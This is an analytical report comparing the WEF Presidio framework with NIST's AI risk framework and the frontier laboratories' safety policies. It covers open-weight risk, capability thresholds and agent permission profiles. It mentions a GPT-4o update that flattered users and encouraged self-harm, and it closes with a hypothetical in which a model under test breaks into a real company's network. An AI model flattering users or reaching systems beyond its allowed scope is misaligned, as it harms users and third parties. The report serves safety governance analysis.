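The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune their models to public questions. In Amazon's results, Ergo similarly beat Opus 5.5 on a public coding test, 74% to 71%, but lost on the company's private tasks, 65% to 85%. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, likewise judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

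A short lag between closed and open models can support either side. If closed models already have an ability, an open model with the same ability may add little. But a closed model's developer can monitor and ban customers, so the open model should be compared with what an attacker can actually get from the closed one. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 verdict on software flaws also looks dated. They knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for flaws, and they assumed that defenders would keep the better tools. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The attackers were researchers, and exploiting a known flaw is different from finding one, but the assumption about defenders now needs checking.

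Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The company's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

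The main objection to marginal risk is that small additions accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, and says companies or regulators must first set a limit on tolerable risk. The 2025 release of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b illustrates the problem. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological know-how, and about as well as other leading open models. Its added risk was therefore arguably small. But the best models in that comparison were within five points of the estimated score of human experts, so small additions had already accumulated to a worrying level of capability.

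### Weights that nobody can recall

The case for caution is strong because a mistake with public weights is permanent. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. Existing copies of such a model keep working even after the developer stops distributing it.

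The permanence of open release also makes any risk estimate made on the day of release less reliable. Later users may fine-tune the model or connect it to new tools, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm.

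The argument still allows open release, because being unable to recall a weak model does little harm. But a laboratory needs stronger evidence before publishing weights than before opening an API, and more of it as models improve. The two arguments are compatible, because a laboratory can estimate the added risk, compare the total with a fixed limit, and allow a margin for later modifications.

The World Economic Forum asks for "careful analysis of risks" along the scale but gives no method. Its list of red-team tests includes attacks such as prompt injection and jailbreaking, but none that change the weights. A laboratory that followed the list before publishing its model would test it with the safeguards on, but anyone who downloaded it could run it without them.

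## How does it compare with the NIST and frontier laboratory frameworks?

The Presidio AI Framework gives a laboratory little help in deciding what to do if tests of its model reveal something alarming, because it has no threshold, metric or rule for stopping. NIST's general method for managing AI risk and the leading laboratories' own rules on dangerous abilities both deal with that decision more directly. The World Economic Forum's paper mentions neither, although NIST's framework and Anthropic's first policy both came out in 2023, so any comparison has to come from outside the paper. Presidio does cover more of the chain from laboratory to user than the laboratories' rules do.

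### NIST's general method

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is for any organisation that designs, builds, uses or assesses AI, so it clearly covers the hospital. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The hospital would govern its summariser by deciding who is responsible for the tool and how much risk to accept. It would map the risks by working out where clinicians will rely on summaries and whom a mistake could hurt. It would measure those risks, perhaps by counting omitted allergies in a sample of letters, and manage them by fixing, limiting or withdrawing the tool. Governing continues throughout, and the hospital would repeat the other three functions as the system changes.

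NIST says that organisations should stop developing and deploying a system that poses unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, until they can manage those risks. Presidio has no equivalent rule. However, NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance and decide which risks are unacceptable, so the rule's strictness depends on the organisation applying it.

In July 2024, six months after Presidio, NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the four functions to 12 risks that generative models create or make worse, from invented facts to assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The profile suggests actions for each risk. For weapons, it says a developer should plan how to test a highly capable model and respond to the results before building it. The profile also suggests setting minimum criteria for approving a release and planning how to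 halt a system that proves too dangerous.

The NIST framework is voluntary, as OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. NIST is now revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That order doesn't concern the framework's four functions, but organisations that used the framework to look for misinformation risks may find less help in the next version.

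### Thresholds at the laboratories

The laboratories' frameworks address a narrower worry, that a model might become able to help cause a catastrophe. For each dangerous ability it names, a laboratory sets a capability threshold, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards, and tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the laboratory should add the safeguards or hold the model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains that one aim is to give a company an urgent reason to build certain safeguards by making them a condition of training its next model.

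OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this pattern most closely. The company tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level it needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. The company also gives warning before it is certain. It concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, then an upcoming model, and announced this a day later in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

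Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", each the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Lower alert thresholds give the company some warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Since April 2026, the company has also tracked some less severe risks. When a model reaches a critical level, the company prepares a safety case, an argument with evidence about the risk that remains after safeguards. It may consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected when deciding if that risk is acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues recommend the same marginal-risk reasoning for open models, and it has the same weakness here.

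Anthropic has moved furthest from the original idea. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was well below the thresholds or already had the required safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The 8 July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

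Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other is when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, and must get an outside review if a report covers such a model and leaves out important information.

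GovAI, a research institute, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't keep. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the new reports rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic's firmest promises now depend on what its competitors do, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether those promises apply.

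### How firm are these promises?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The four areas have equal weight. Scores range from 0% for a criterion that a policy doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

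Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Any company could have scored 54% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

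These marks grade companies' written promises, not how safely they behave. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share test results. The grading criteria are also deliberately demanding. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Two of the leading policies have changed since the study, which graded Anthropic's May 2025 version. Google DeepMind published its current version in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, describes that version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

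Presidio would score very badly on the same criteria, since it has no risk tolerance, threshold or commitment to pause. The comparison would be slightly unfair, because the criteria are meant for judging companies' promises about their own models, and the World Economic Forum doesn't build any.

### The three approaches side by side

| | Presidio | NIST | Laboratory frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
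| Who it addresses | Model creators, adapters and two kinds of user | Any organisation that builds, uses or assesses AI | The laboratory that wrote it |
| What it covers | Generative models, from data to integration, and harms of any size | All AI systems and their risks, with extra guidance on generative AI | Severe or catastrophic risks from the most capable models |
| What triggers action | The model enters a new phase of its life cycle | A risk exceeds the organisation's own tolerance | The model reaches or approaches a capability threshold |
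| Who checks | Internal validators, and external auditors if the company wants certification | Independent assessors, or staff who did not build the system | Mostly the laboratory's own staff, with some outside review |
| What follows a failure | The paper sets no consequence | The organisation reduces the risk or stops | The laboratory adds safeguards, delays or halts, with exceptions |
| How it changes | The alliance lists no later version | NIST reviews it regularly and is revising it now | Each laboratory rewrites its own; Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026 |

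All three began as voluntary schemes, but the laboratories' frameworks now have some legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Developers can also use their frameworks to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document matching its practices to both sets of rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

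### A dangerous result in biology

Suppose the laboratory in the hospital example tests its model shortly before release. It finds that the model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known biological weapon.

If the laboratory relied on Presidio alone, it might never run this test. The paper lists harmful biological compounds among the possible misuses of a model, but not among the things red teamers should test for. If the laboratory did find the problem, Presidio recommends adding guardrails while the model can still be changed, restricting use, documenting the model's limits, and considering carefully how openly to release it. The building phase ends with an approval, but the paper gives no standard for granting one, so the laboratory could approve the model with its dangerous ability and still be following the framework.

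Under NIST's profile, the laboratory would already have a test plan and criteria for approval. It would compare the result with its own risk tolerance, then decide whether to proceed, add safeguards or stop. A second laboratory with a higher tolerance could get the same result and release its model.

This ability would roughly match OpenAI's High threshold, so the company would need adequate safeguards before release. According to The Decoder, OpenAI bases the release decision on one report about the model's capabilities and another about how well the safeguards work.

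The result also fits Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. The company would apply at least its existing protections for such models, which include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, ongoing searches for ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Its promises to delay don't cover either threshold, because they apply only to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

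Google DeepMind would assess the model against its critical level for such weapons. If the model had reached that level, the company would prepare a safety case and release the model only if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. It could keep developing the model and using it internally without the safeguards required for release, but it would still have to judge the weights adequately secured.

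The laboratories' frameworks are clearly better for this decision because they connect particular test results to particular safeguards, although each company judges its own case. They are much less useful to the software firm, which might weaken those safeguards by fine-tuning the model on medical letters. They also do little about ordinary failures. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill a patient even if the model is far below any capability threshold. Presidio at least calls for the laboratory to pass on what it knows about the model's limits, and for the firm to add guardrails for its own use. A laboratory could sensibly use a threshold to decide whether to release a model and use Presidio to work out what its customers need to know.

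### The promised checklist

The paper promised a fuller list of guardrails and a checklist for assessing a model's risks and guardrails across its life cycle, which could fill some of these gaps. Neither appears on the World Economic Forum's timeline for the alliance, which runs to June 2026, or in the catalogue on the Forum's *Our Reports* page. The closest match in the catalogue is a September 2025 playbook on responsible AI, with nine "plays" for turning principles into practice. It is for businesses and governments in general, and its summary doesn't mention Presidio.

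The group that wrote Presidio has moved on to AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out steps towards a goal, often using other software. The alliance has published three papers on them with the consultancy Capgemini, starting with a primer in December 2024. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), published in November 2025, classifies agents by role, autonomy, predictability and context, and recommends proportionate safeguards. The third paper, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), appeared in May 2026 and is the only publication on the group's current page, the World Economic Forum's *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities*.

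### A profile for each agent

The May 2026 paper introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a record of what an organisation allows one agent to do in one workflow. Suppose the hospital replaces its summariser with an agent that reads letters, books follow-up appointments and proposes changes to prescriptions. The hospital would record the agent's purpose and limits, and the systems, data and people it deals with. It would also sort the agent's possible actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. Booking an appointment might be permitted, while changing a prescription would be conditional on a doctor's approval.

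The rest of the profile covers the technical controls that enforce those limits, the test results that justify using the agent, a log of incidents and changes, and the signatures of the people responsible. The hospital would complete the profile in three phases (design, deployment and monitoring) and would have to meet set criteria before moving to the next phase. Giving the agent more freedom later would require new evidence and new approval.

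The profile doesn't use Presidio's four roles or cite the earlier paper, though it cites NIST several times. The World Economic Forum instead distinguishes developers from adopters, and asks for a named deployment owner, a risk owner who approves the agent's powers, and supervisors who check its most consequential actions. These roles suit the hospital much better than Presidio's. As the adopter, the hospital would be accountable for what the agent does in its workflow, including faults in the connection to its records system. The profile also covers retirement, which Presidio's life cycle omits. The hospital would revoke the agent's access and hand its tasks to a person or another system.

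The paper's checklists are for organisations that deploy agents, so they do not fulfil the promise made in 2024. The paper keeps the idea of shifting left, since its foreword calls for governance from the design stage. It also has a stopping mechanism, because it requires staff to be able to pause an agent and revoke its access, although each organisation sets its own criteria for release. It lacks a way to judge whether the underlying model is safe enough to release. The World Economic Forum warns that a flaw in one foundation model can spread to every agent built on it, so the model creator's duties still matter.

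### When the model itself acts

Presidio's roles fit less well when a model acts on its own. Suppose the laboratory tests its model's hacking abilities on a company network it believes is simulated. A configuration error has connected the test to the internet, and the model breaks into a real company's system while carrying out its task.

Presidio would still make the laboratory responsible as the model's creator, but its categories of actor are little help in explaining how the harm happens. Nobody has asked the model to attack a real organisation, so this is not misuse by a user. The company that owns the system is not a creator, adapter or user of the model, so it has no place in the scheme. The harm also comes from testing, which Presidio treats as a safeguard. Its six guardrails mostly concern what a model produces and who may use it, but this test needs firm limits on what the model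 can reach.

The newer profile addresses that problem more directly. Its users specify which systems an agent may access, what enforces that limit, and who can stop the agent. It also calls for tests in an environment that prevents irreversible actions. Completing the form would not correct the configuration error, though, and someone would still have to check before the test began that the model could not reach the internet.
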